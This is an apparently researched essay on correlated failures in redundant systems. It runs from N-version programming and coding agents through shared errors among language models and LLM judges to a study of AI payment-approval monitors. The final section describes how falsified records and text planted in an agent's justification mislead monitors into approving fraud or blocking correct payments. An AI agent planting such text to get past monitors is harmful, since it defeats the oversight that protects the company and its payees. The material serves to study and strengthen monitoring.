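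In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. In Kelly's experiment, the average version failed in 27% of cases and the average set of three in 20%, though Kelly may have chosen difficult cases. The 200 tests were only an entry check, because the students had already tested their own programs. Knight and Leveson answered the objection about voting by reporting that a separate vote on each output gave the same results.

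They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults in the program text. A vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and different faults can also make them do so. None of the critics had tested statistically for independence. A NASA team that included Kelly did so with 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected independence.

The critics were right that quality matters, since programs with fewer faults have fewer faults in common. Bishop reports that in a later experiment with a stricter process, the average set of three failed about 13 times less often than a single program. But Knight and Leveson's students achieved a larger improvement without a prescribed process, so the process cannot be the only factor.

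Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one task and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. They objected to relying on it for extremely high reliability, such as the limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. By Littlewood and colleagues' method, confirming a limit of one failure in a billion demands would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

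### The same task with AI programmers

Language models can write extra versions of a program more cheaply than several hired teams. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents that write and correct programs (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used five agent systems and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 entry tests.

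On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues calculated the majority vote for all 17,296 sets of three programs and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

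The averages make voting look more effective than it was for most programs. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each, so much of the drop in the average to 131 comes from outvoting one bad program. The median was zero both for single programs and for sets of three.

Of the 11,844 sets that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs with no failures, so the vote was bound to succeed. The other 1,548 contained at least two faulty programs, but their faults never defeated the vote. The remaining 5,452 sets also contained at least two faulty programs. They failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Failure counts this similar suggest that one shared mistake caused nearly all of the failures.

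The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The check requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

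This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs from different agents, and 87 of them failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from the same agent, 34 out of 52 did, a slightly higher proportion. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average vote. But a developer would need tests with known answers to find this out.

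### Which differences between programs help

Results from a single task cannot establish whether the pattern is general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, July 2026). The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the largest ones available. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

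They measured what fraction of the improvement expected under independence the vote achieved:

Fraction achieved = (result of the vote − average single program) ÷ (result expected under independence − average single program)

With five programs, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Independence would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so the vote achieved 0.44 of the possible gain. With three programs, the fraction was 0.43. It depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

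| What varies between the three programs | Fraction achieved if it is the same | Fraction achieved if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Giving one model different instructions therefore adds little diversity. Some pairs of different models also complement each other better than others. Sets of three drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain, the best result for any pair. With one pair of weak models, voting among five programs did worse than an average single program.

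The most diverse combination was not the most reliable. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 when their programs voted, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A weaker model adds new mistakes as well as different strengths.

Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. Nogueira and colleagues' measure assumes that all tests within each group are equally hard, so some of the correlation may reflect difficult tests. Two wrong programs can defeat a vote whatever the reason for the correlation.

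Programs can also fail in different ways because of the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had used overall properties of a grid, such as its size, and ignored how the values were arranged. Voting among such programs may correct errors on some inputs, but the programs may still fail together on others.

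### Errors shared across vendors

Models from different companies may make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same human-written code. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) covers 331,000 C programs written by nine models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. The researchers removed near-duplicates and checked the rest with a tool that mathematically analyses a program's possible states. The tool found security flaws in 62% of the programs, ranging from 51% to 67% by model.

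The same three errors were the most common for every model. Two involved using an empty or invalid memory address. The third was reading input without limiting its length, so that a long entry could overwrite other data. Their shares varied widely between models. For example, the input error made up 9% of the flaws from one model and 43% of those from another.

These models are now old, but *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for three newer platforms. Every script in that study contained vulnerabilities, and the platforms differed too little to recommend one as safer.

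Other research emphasises the differences between models. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examines 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, all written by one of seven models, and finds that the types of error vary strongly across models and languages. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) also concludes that different models tend to produce different bugs, although these often overlap with common human mistakes.

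Both findings can be true, since models may make the same kinds of error at different rates. Neither measures whether models fail together, because Tihanyi and colleagues did not have the models write the same programs, and two models prone to the input error could make it in different programs. Their study makes a shared cause plausible, while the experiments by Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues show that programs from different models fail on the same inputs.

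### The shared specification

All these voting experiments depend on a correct answer that someone has defined in advance. If the specification describes the wrong behavior, every version that follows it is wrong in the same way. A reference program based on that specification is wrong too, so the shared error counts as a success.

Bishop's review suggests that specifications are a major source of common faults. In one experiment with programs for nuclear reactor protection, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, which all the teams used. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programming mistakes but few of the specification faults.

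Comparing versions can reveal an unclear specification if the teams interpret it differently. In another reactor experiment, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, all seven remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Five of them each affected only one version, so a comparison could expose them. When researchers later repeated the testing and investigated every disagreement instead of accepting the majority answer, they found 31 of 33 faults. They also found a fault shared by programs they had considered perfect because the original acceptance test was wrong.

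Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment and believed it caused none of the faults their programs shared. Ron and colleagues nevertheless found that the same specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Two readings were mathematically equivalent but gave different results in borderline cases because of rounding. Some of the failures they counted may therefore come from reasonable interpretations that differ from the reference program's.

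Separately written tests do not solve the problem if they share a source of error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by language models focused on the mistakes that models typically make and neglected many that people make. Ghanem distinguishes between checking a program against a model's own expectations, against a written specification and against the need the program is meant to serve. Only a check against that need can reveal that the specification is wrong, and Ghanem gives people the final authority over it.

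A flaw in a specification can cause the same fault in every version of a program, just as calibrating with the wrong gas makes every cell in a rebreather read incorrectly. AI monitors that all apply the same written policy can share a fault in this way. If the policy forbids deleting a customer database but does not mention the backups, three monitors may apply it correctly and still approve an action that destroys the only remaining copy. A test that scored the monitors against the same policy would mark all three verdicts correct.

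## Surveys of errors across many language models

Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by their test scores, often store each model's answer to every question, so researchers can compare hundreds of models on thousands of questions. The models answer separately, and an answer key serves the same purpose as the reference program in the programming experiments.

### How often two wrong models give the same answer

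*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covered 71 models from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, and 349 from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, economics and computer science.

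Some agreement is due to chance. The HELM questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes chance agreement much rarer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
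| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Agreement was above the chance level for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face. Some pairs made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 HELM questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

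They then used regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Sharing an architecture (the design of the neural network) added 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and they had no estimate for architecture because many of the models are proprietary.

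More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The regression predicts 52% agreement for two HELM models that are both one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74% for two that are both one standard deviation more accurate. The same comparison on Hugging Face gives 39% and 45%.

The architecture effect is hard to interpret because many of the Hugging Face models are versions that individuals adapted from a few base models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Two models with the same architecture therefore often share much of their training, and the 7.6 points may come from the architecture or from the training.

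In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two average models from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any error in the human rating affects both models' errors. If the human rating and the two model ratings were all equally noisy and independent, the correlation would still be 0.5.

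The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked people independently at random. Part of this gap may reflect unsuitable applicants rather than errors.

### Allowing for accuracy with CAPA

Kim and colleagues' main measure compares two models only on the questions both get wrong. Counting agreement on all questions would use more of the data, but it would make accurate models look alike because they are usually right. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both answer 81% of the questions correctly.

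Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). The calculation has three steps.

The first step is to calculate the observed agreement, which is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. For each question, the researcher multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. If one model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the result is 0.35 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.44. The observed agreement is the average of these results over all questions.

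The second step is to calculate how often two independent models of the same quality would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, which are close to their accuracies if the models are well calibrated. Then:

Chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of [1 ÷ (number of options − 1)]

The first term covers cases where both models are right. The second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

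The last step expresses the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means they agree less often than independent ones would. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions and agree on 87% of them. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 ÷ 3 = 0.813, so CAPA is about 0.3. Two models with 50% accuracy have a chance agreement of 0.333 and reach about the same CAPA if they agree on 53% of the questions. In both cases, the excess over chance is about 30% of the largest excess possible.

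The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, independent models will often choose it, and CAPA counts their agreement as similarity. Kim and colleagues' chance level has the same weakness.

### Judges that share the mistakes

Developers often use one model as a judge to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the judge treats its own answers as correct. On HELM, they used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate models.

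A judge of this kind makes two sorts of error. It credits wrong answers that match its own, and it rejects right answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Suppose there are 100 questions, the judge is wrong on 20, the tested model is wrong on 40, and both are wrong on 15. The tested model has 60 right answers, but the judge is wrong on five of those questions, so it credits only 55. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15 shared failures, the tested model gains five undeserved points, and its score of 60 happens to be correct. If they do so on 60%, it gains nine and scores 64.

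Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test. The judges did not see the correct answers. The researchers calculated the similarity between each judge and model separately, using a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

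Goel and colleagues point out that these are correlations. To prove that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. The pattern still suggests that using a judge from a different company does not guarantee independent judgments.

### The trend with capability

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend appeared on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and within the subject areas of both.

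This matches the effect of accuracy that Kim and colleagues found, but the two results are not independent because both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Any flaw in its questions would affect both results. HELM provides more independent support, although its questions come from an older version of the same family of tests.

If the trend is real, it supports Littlewood's doubt that the shared fraction of failures stays constant as components improve. Voting would still become more reliable as the models improve, but by less than a calculation that assumes a fixed correlation would predict.

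### Three forecasters worth about 1.2

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared errors in forecasts. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Because some models may have learned the outcomes during training, Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The mean rose to 0.78.

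Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at about 1.3. The standard formula gives a lower figure:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

Spiro quotes a version of the same formula, which also gives 1.18, but does not show how 1.3 was calculated. It is most likely 1 ÷ 0.77, the upper limit for any number of models. Squaring the correlation by mistake would have given 1.37. The difference between 1.18 and 1.3 hardly matters in practice, since both mean that two extra models add little.

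A more serious problem is that the errors are measured against the same outcomes, which raises the correlation by itself. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the questions and answer 0.5, give or take an independent random error of about 0.1. If half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96, even though they share no misconceptions. Spiro gives no baseline that allows for this, so 0.77 does not measure shared flaws in the models.

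Other results in the study are better evidence of such flaws. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so the outcomes were more predictable than the models' forecasts suggest. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias does not affect the correlation, because adding a constant to every error leaves a correlation unchanged.

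### Newer models

The newest models in the surveys by Kim et al. and Goel et al. date from late 2024, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are about as old. In several 2026 studies, researchers looked for shared errors in later models.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a smaller set of 15, Chen compared models from the same provider with models from different ones:

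| Questions | Error correlation, same provider | Error correlation, different providers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of four easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On the easier tests, three models from one provider would be equivalent to about 1.46 independent models, and three from different providers to about 1.56, so choosing different providers helps only a little.

Chen also found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. As with three components, pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails together, and Chen attributes the excess to shared causes that affect every model on certain questions. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A vote among these models would fail at least that often, because it cannot select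 a correct answer that no model has given.

Multiple-choice tests may hide some of these failures, because a few models out of many will guess correctly. When Chen asked the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond without showing the options, 12.7% of them received no correct answer from any model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the mistakes on these items, the judge reported a contradiction that the answer key did not list.

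Voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best of them was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These studies show that models released in 2026 still share many errors. The studies use different questions and measures from the earlier surveys, so they cannot show whether the overlap has grown since 2024.

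### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the shared errors: the models learn from the same web text, they train on each other's outputs, their developers use similar methods, the answer keys contain mistakes, and some questions are hard for all models. The surveys give some evidence about answer keys and hard questions. They do little to distinguish the first three explanations, because they compare finished models whose developers often keep the training data secret.

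If a test's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and all of these models appear to make the same mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore distinguishes real model errors from faulty questions or keys and from correct answers that the marking program fails to recognise. An early version of Chen's program misread long answers, so its accuracy figure for one model, Llama-4-Maverick, was off by 26 percentage points. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer tests contained mistakes copied from older ones, including MMLU-Pro.

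A few wrong answer keys could by themselves produce a similar rise in agreement with capability. Suppose 3% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and the models fail independently and choose their wrong answers at random. Two models that truly answer 60% of the questions correctly would give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the chance level of a third. Two that truly answer 90% correctly would do so on about 73%, because most of their apparent shared failures are correct answers marked wrong. CAPA would also rise, from 0.02 to 0.19. Repeating the two large surveys without the faulty questions would show how much of their trend comes from wrong keys.

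Mistakes in answer keys cannot explain all of the correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.83 between their errors, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

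Contradictions can reveal shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to answer yes, such contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

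**Hard questions and tempting answers.** Two models are more likely to both be wrong on a difficult question, which is enough to raise Chen's correlations. Kim and colleagues measured agreement on the same wrong answer, which difficulty alone does not explain. One wrong option also has to be more attractive than the others. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not the main reason for the trend with capability.

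Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct directly for tempting wrong options. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 models in their survey to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. The correction shows which pairs are unusually alike. It also removes errors that all 38 models learned from the same source, so it cannot show whether models chose the same wrong answer because the option was tempting or because they had the same training.

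Large collections of training text contain many factual errors, and models sometimes reproduce them, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Later training corrects some common misconceptions. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters on Metaculus were overconfident about roughly the same topics as the models were later (correlation 0.87). The models may have picked up these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

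**Training on other models' outputs.** Developers sometimes train a new model on text written by an existing one, which can pass on the existing model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues reduced this effect by comparing only models from different developers, but a company can also train its model on another company's outputs. An undisclosed connection, of this or some other kind, could explain why the Google and Writer models gave almost identical wrong answers. Tieman and Markou suspect that such training contributes to the general similarity of models, but they call this an intuition and did not test it.

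**Similar methods.** Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models given extra training in following instructions. In an analysis they call preliminary, they also looked at Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models err differently. Training in following instructions may also involve text from other models, so the first finding could reflect shared methods, shared data or both.

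Test conditions can also add a little correlation. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether certain questions tend to be answered right or wrong together across 24 models. Beyond differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rotating the options exposes the preference, because it stays with the letter while the correct answer moves.

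### Choosing models with different errors

An operator can reduce shared errors, even without knowing their cause, by choosing models that fail on different questions. Picking models from different families is a common approach, and Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 models with public weights. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, and counted how often two models treated the same false claim as true.

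With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the rate of shared false acceptances was only slightly lower for different families (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35 versus 0.42), but the rate of shared false acceptances was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

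The reason is that the joint error rate also depends on how often each model is wrong. If both models accept false claims with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both accept a false claim) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering p to 0.15 reduces the joint rate to 6.8%. Pairing a model with a more accurate one from the same family can therefore work better than pairing it with a weaker one from another family. Nogueira and colleagues similarly found that a strong program could beat a more diverse set.

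Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide to how similar two models are than their family names. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from models that included GPT-5.6 and came from 20 providers. They then measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, which indicates how much structure the answers share, and corrected for answer length and the characters used.

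Groups of five models that were diverse by this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6. The improvement is modest, but the measure needs no answer key and uses prompts unrelated to the test questions.

Voting works better when wrong answers can differ from one another. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. When Liu instead chose among the same solutions by the agreement of four models from different companies, accuracy rose to 56.7%, the highest possible with those solutions. On a larger set of 500 problems, all four models gave the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time.

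The four models gave the same wrong answer to 3% of the questions on GPQA, the science test, and to 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro figure is doubtful because Liu's panel reached only 46% accuracy on that test, while one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on its own in Chen's test. A gap this large suggests that Liu's settings or grading program caused many of the apparent errors. The mathematics result is more convincing because wrong numerical answers can vary widely.

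When two models give yes-or-no verdicts and both are wrong, they must give the same wrong answer, which makes the choice of models more important. Among Gorbett and colleagues' pairs, the rate of shared false acceptances ranged from 0.5% to 29%, while the difference between same-family and mixed pairs was only about one percentage point. Testing a particular pair on claims with known answers is therefore much more informative than knowing which companies made the two models.

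## Direct tests of AI monitors

An AI monitor judges an action from records that may be false and that other monitors may also be reading, whereas benchmark questions reach every model unaltered. Ghanem treats this shared context as a separate reason AI checkers may fail together, alongside shared training data, a shared base model and a shared vendor. To measure its effect, a researcher has to vary what the monitors read as well as which models they use. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, varied both for monitors that approve or block payments.

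### Twelve monitors and three records

In Zanolini's test, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. It submits the recipient, account number, amount, currency, payment reference and a short written justification. Three records contain the correct details: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Any one of them is enough to check the payment, so a monitor's verdict is always either right or wrong.

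Each monitor is a language model that reads the original request, the proposed payment, the justification and one of the three records. Zanolini used four small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Zanolini paired each model with each record, making 12 monitors.

Some of the cases were ordinary payments. In the others, Zanolini falsified one record, planted text in a record or in the justification, or did both, to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked. In a preliminary check on ordinary payments, no monitor approved any of 20 frauds, and none blocked more than 3 of 20 correct payments.

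Zanolini ran a pilot study with 2,200 cases and then a confirmatory study with 6,560 new ones. Before collecting the data for each, Zanolini pre-registered the hypotheses and the results that would refute them.

### Lists of joint failures

Beta factors and error correlations describe how often components fail together on typical cases. They are less useful against an attacker, who can choose cases that make particular monitors fail. Zanolini instead borrows a method from distributed computing, the study of how computers can work together reliably. The designer lists the sets of components that could fail together, then looks for a rule that works whichever set fails.

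Zanolini keeps a separate list for each of the two kinds of error a monitor can make. The false-approval list contains the sets of monitors that could all wrongly approve the same fraud, and the false-block list contains the sets that could all wrongly block the same correct payment.

An example with three monitors shows how the lists work. Model A reads the invoice, model B reads the portal, and monitor C, a fixed program, compares the payment with the accounting record. Suppose an attacker can falsify one record or plant one text, and that planted texts can make language models block payments but cannot make them approve fraudulent ones.

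A false record misleads only the monitor that reads it, so the false-approval list is {A}, {B} and {C}. If at least two monitors must approve, no single false record can get a fraudulent payment approved. But one planted text may make both models, A and B, block a correct payment, which puts {A, B} on the false-block list. The payment is then blocked because only C approves it.

A different voting rule would not help, because the operator sees the same verdicts in two opposite situations:

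| Situation | Model A (invoice) | Model B (portal) | Program C (accounting record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, planted text | Block | Block | Approve |
| Fraud, false accounting record | Block | Block | Approve |

If the rule allows payment when only C approves, it lets the fraud through. Otherwise, it blocks the correct payment. This happens because {C} from one list and {A, B} from the other together include every monitor. Zanolini proves that a rule can avoid both errors if and only if no such pair exists.

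If a second fixed program replaces model B, requiring two approvals works in every listed case. Planted text misleads only model A, so the two programs still approve the correct payment, and a false record still misleads only one monitor. However, if all three monitors read the same invoice, a false invoice can mislead all of them, and no voting rule can help.

To build the lists from data, Zanolini tried each false record or planted text on 20 payments in the pilot and 40 in the confirmation. Zanolini listed a monitor under an attack if the monitor was wrong on at least half of the payments.

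### What misled the monitors

The false-approval list in the confirmation contained three sets of monitors: the four that read the invoice, the four that read the accounting record and the four that read the portal. In 99.9% of the 3,120 attacked fraud cases, any monitors that wrongly approved had all read the same source. The pilot showed the same pattern.

Part of this result follows from the design. Each monitor saw only one record, so a false invoice could not reach a monitor that read the portal. But the experiment did test whether using different models would protect against a false record, and it did not, since all four could fail together. In the pilot, texts planted in the justification, which all 12 monitors read, caused a false approval in one of 4,320 verdicts.

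The monitors' instructions probably contributed to that low number. Zanolini's original prompt did not ask for a field-by-field comparison, and Llama approved 6 of 20 plain frauds under that prompt when it read the accounting record. Zanolini changed the prompt before testing any attacks, and acknowledges that the change may be why false approvals stayed so neatly within one record.

False blocks spread across all three records. Each of the five sets on the confirmation's false-block list contained 8 to 10 of the 12 monitors. False blocks depended mainly on how readily a model followed planted instructions. Zanolini aimed each of 38 texts at one or two models, but a text aimed at one model often worked on another. All 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments, while 17 did so with Qwen, 9 with Llama and none with Gemma.

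These texts reached all 12 monitors through the justification. When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the monitors, no text made any of the four models block more than 6.7% of correct payments. Both kinds of joint failure therefore came through shared inputs. Each record went to four monitors, and the justification went to all 12.

Sharing a model mattered much less than sharing a record. Across all pairs of monitors in the confirmation, failing together had a rank correlation of 0.70 with reading the same record, but only 0.01 with using the same model. The design accounts for some of this difference too, because false records could mislead only the monitors that read them.

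Pairs of monitors that erred together on ordinary payments were no more likely to fail together under attack (rank correlation −0.11). Correlations like those Kim and colleagues found on question benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to joint failures under attack. This evidence is limited because the monitors made few errors on ordinary payments, so the correlation between those errors is hard to estimate.

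### Counting records instead of votes

Simply counting approvals works badly with these monitors. A false record can produce four false approvals, so a safe rule must require at least five. But planted text can make eight to ten monitors block a correct payment, which leaves only two to four approvals, so the rule stops the payment.

Zanolini's alternative is to count records. A payment goes ahead if the monitors that approve it have, between them, read at least two different records. Two approvals are enough if one is based on the invoice and the other on the portal, but four approvals based only on the invoice are not.

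To compare the rules at equal safety, Zanolini chose the settings of each voting rule on half of the attacks, allowing no more than 1% false approvals where possible. The other half gave these results:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals cover at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
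| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote gives more influence to monitors that were more accurate on the first half. Zanolini had selected it as the best vote, yet it blocked 6.5 percentage points more correct payments than the two-record rule (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini had set 5 points in advance as the smallest difference that would count. The gap was at least 5 points in four other divisions of the attacks, but it was smaller, between 3.6 and 5.3 points, on texts aimed at a model that the first half had left out.

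Most payments in this comparison involved a false record or a planted text, so the percentages do not predict how many ordinary payments a company would block. Under the two-record rule, a fraud still goes through if a false invoice misleads its readers and one reader of another record makes a chance error. A stricter version, which requires at least two approvals besides those from any one record, let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

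The rule also assumes that the records are independent. If the portal and the accounting system both copy their account numbers from the same file, they count as one record.

### The worst case and the fixed program

A low average error rate does not rule out an attack that defeats every rule. Zanolini tested for this in the pilot with a single list of monitor sets covering both kinds of error, wrongly blocking a payment and approving a fraud. Two of the sets together included all 12 monitors, so under the standard theory no rule could be reliable. But both sets contained monitors that had wrongly blocked payments, and neither set could have approved a fraud. Zanolini therefore split the list by kind of error. Because the idea came from the pilot data, it needed a test on new data.

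The split lists also failed in the confirmation. One text aimed at Gemma made ten monitors block correct payments. Only Qwen and Gemma, which both read the invoice, still approved them. If the invoice were false, the same two could approve a fraud while the other ten blocked it. As in the three-monitor example, no rule can distinguish these two cases.

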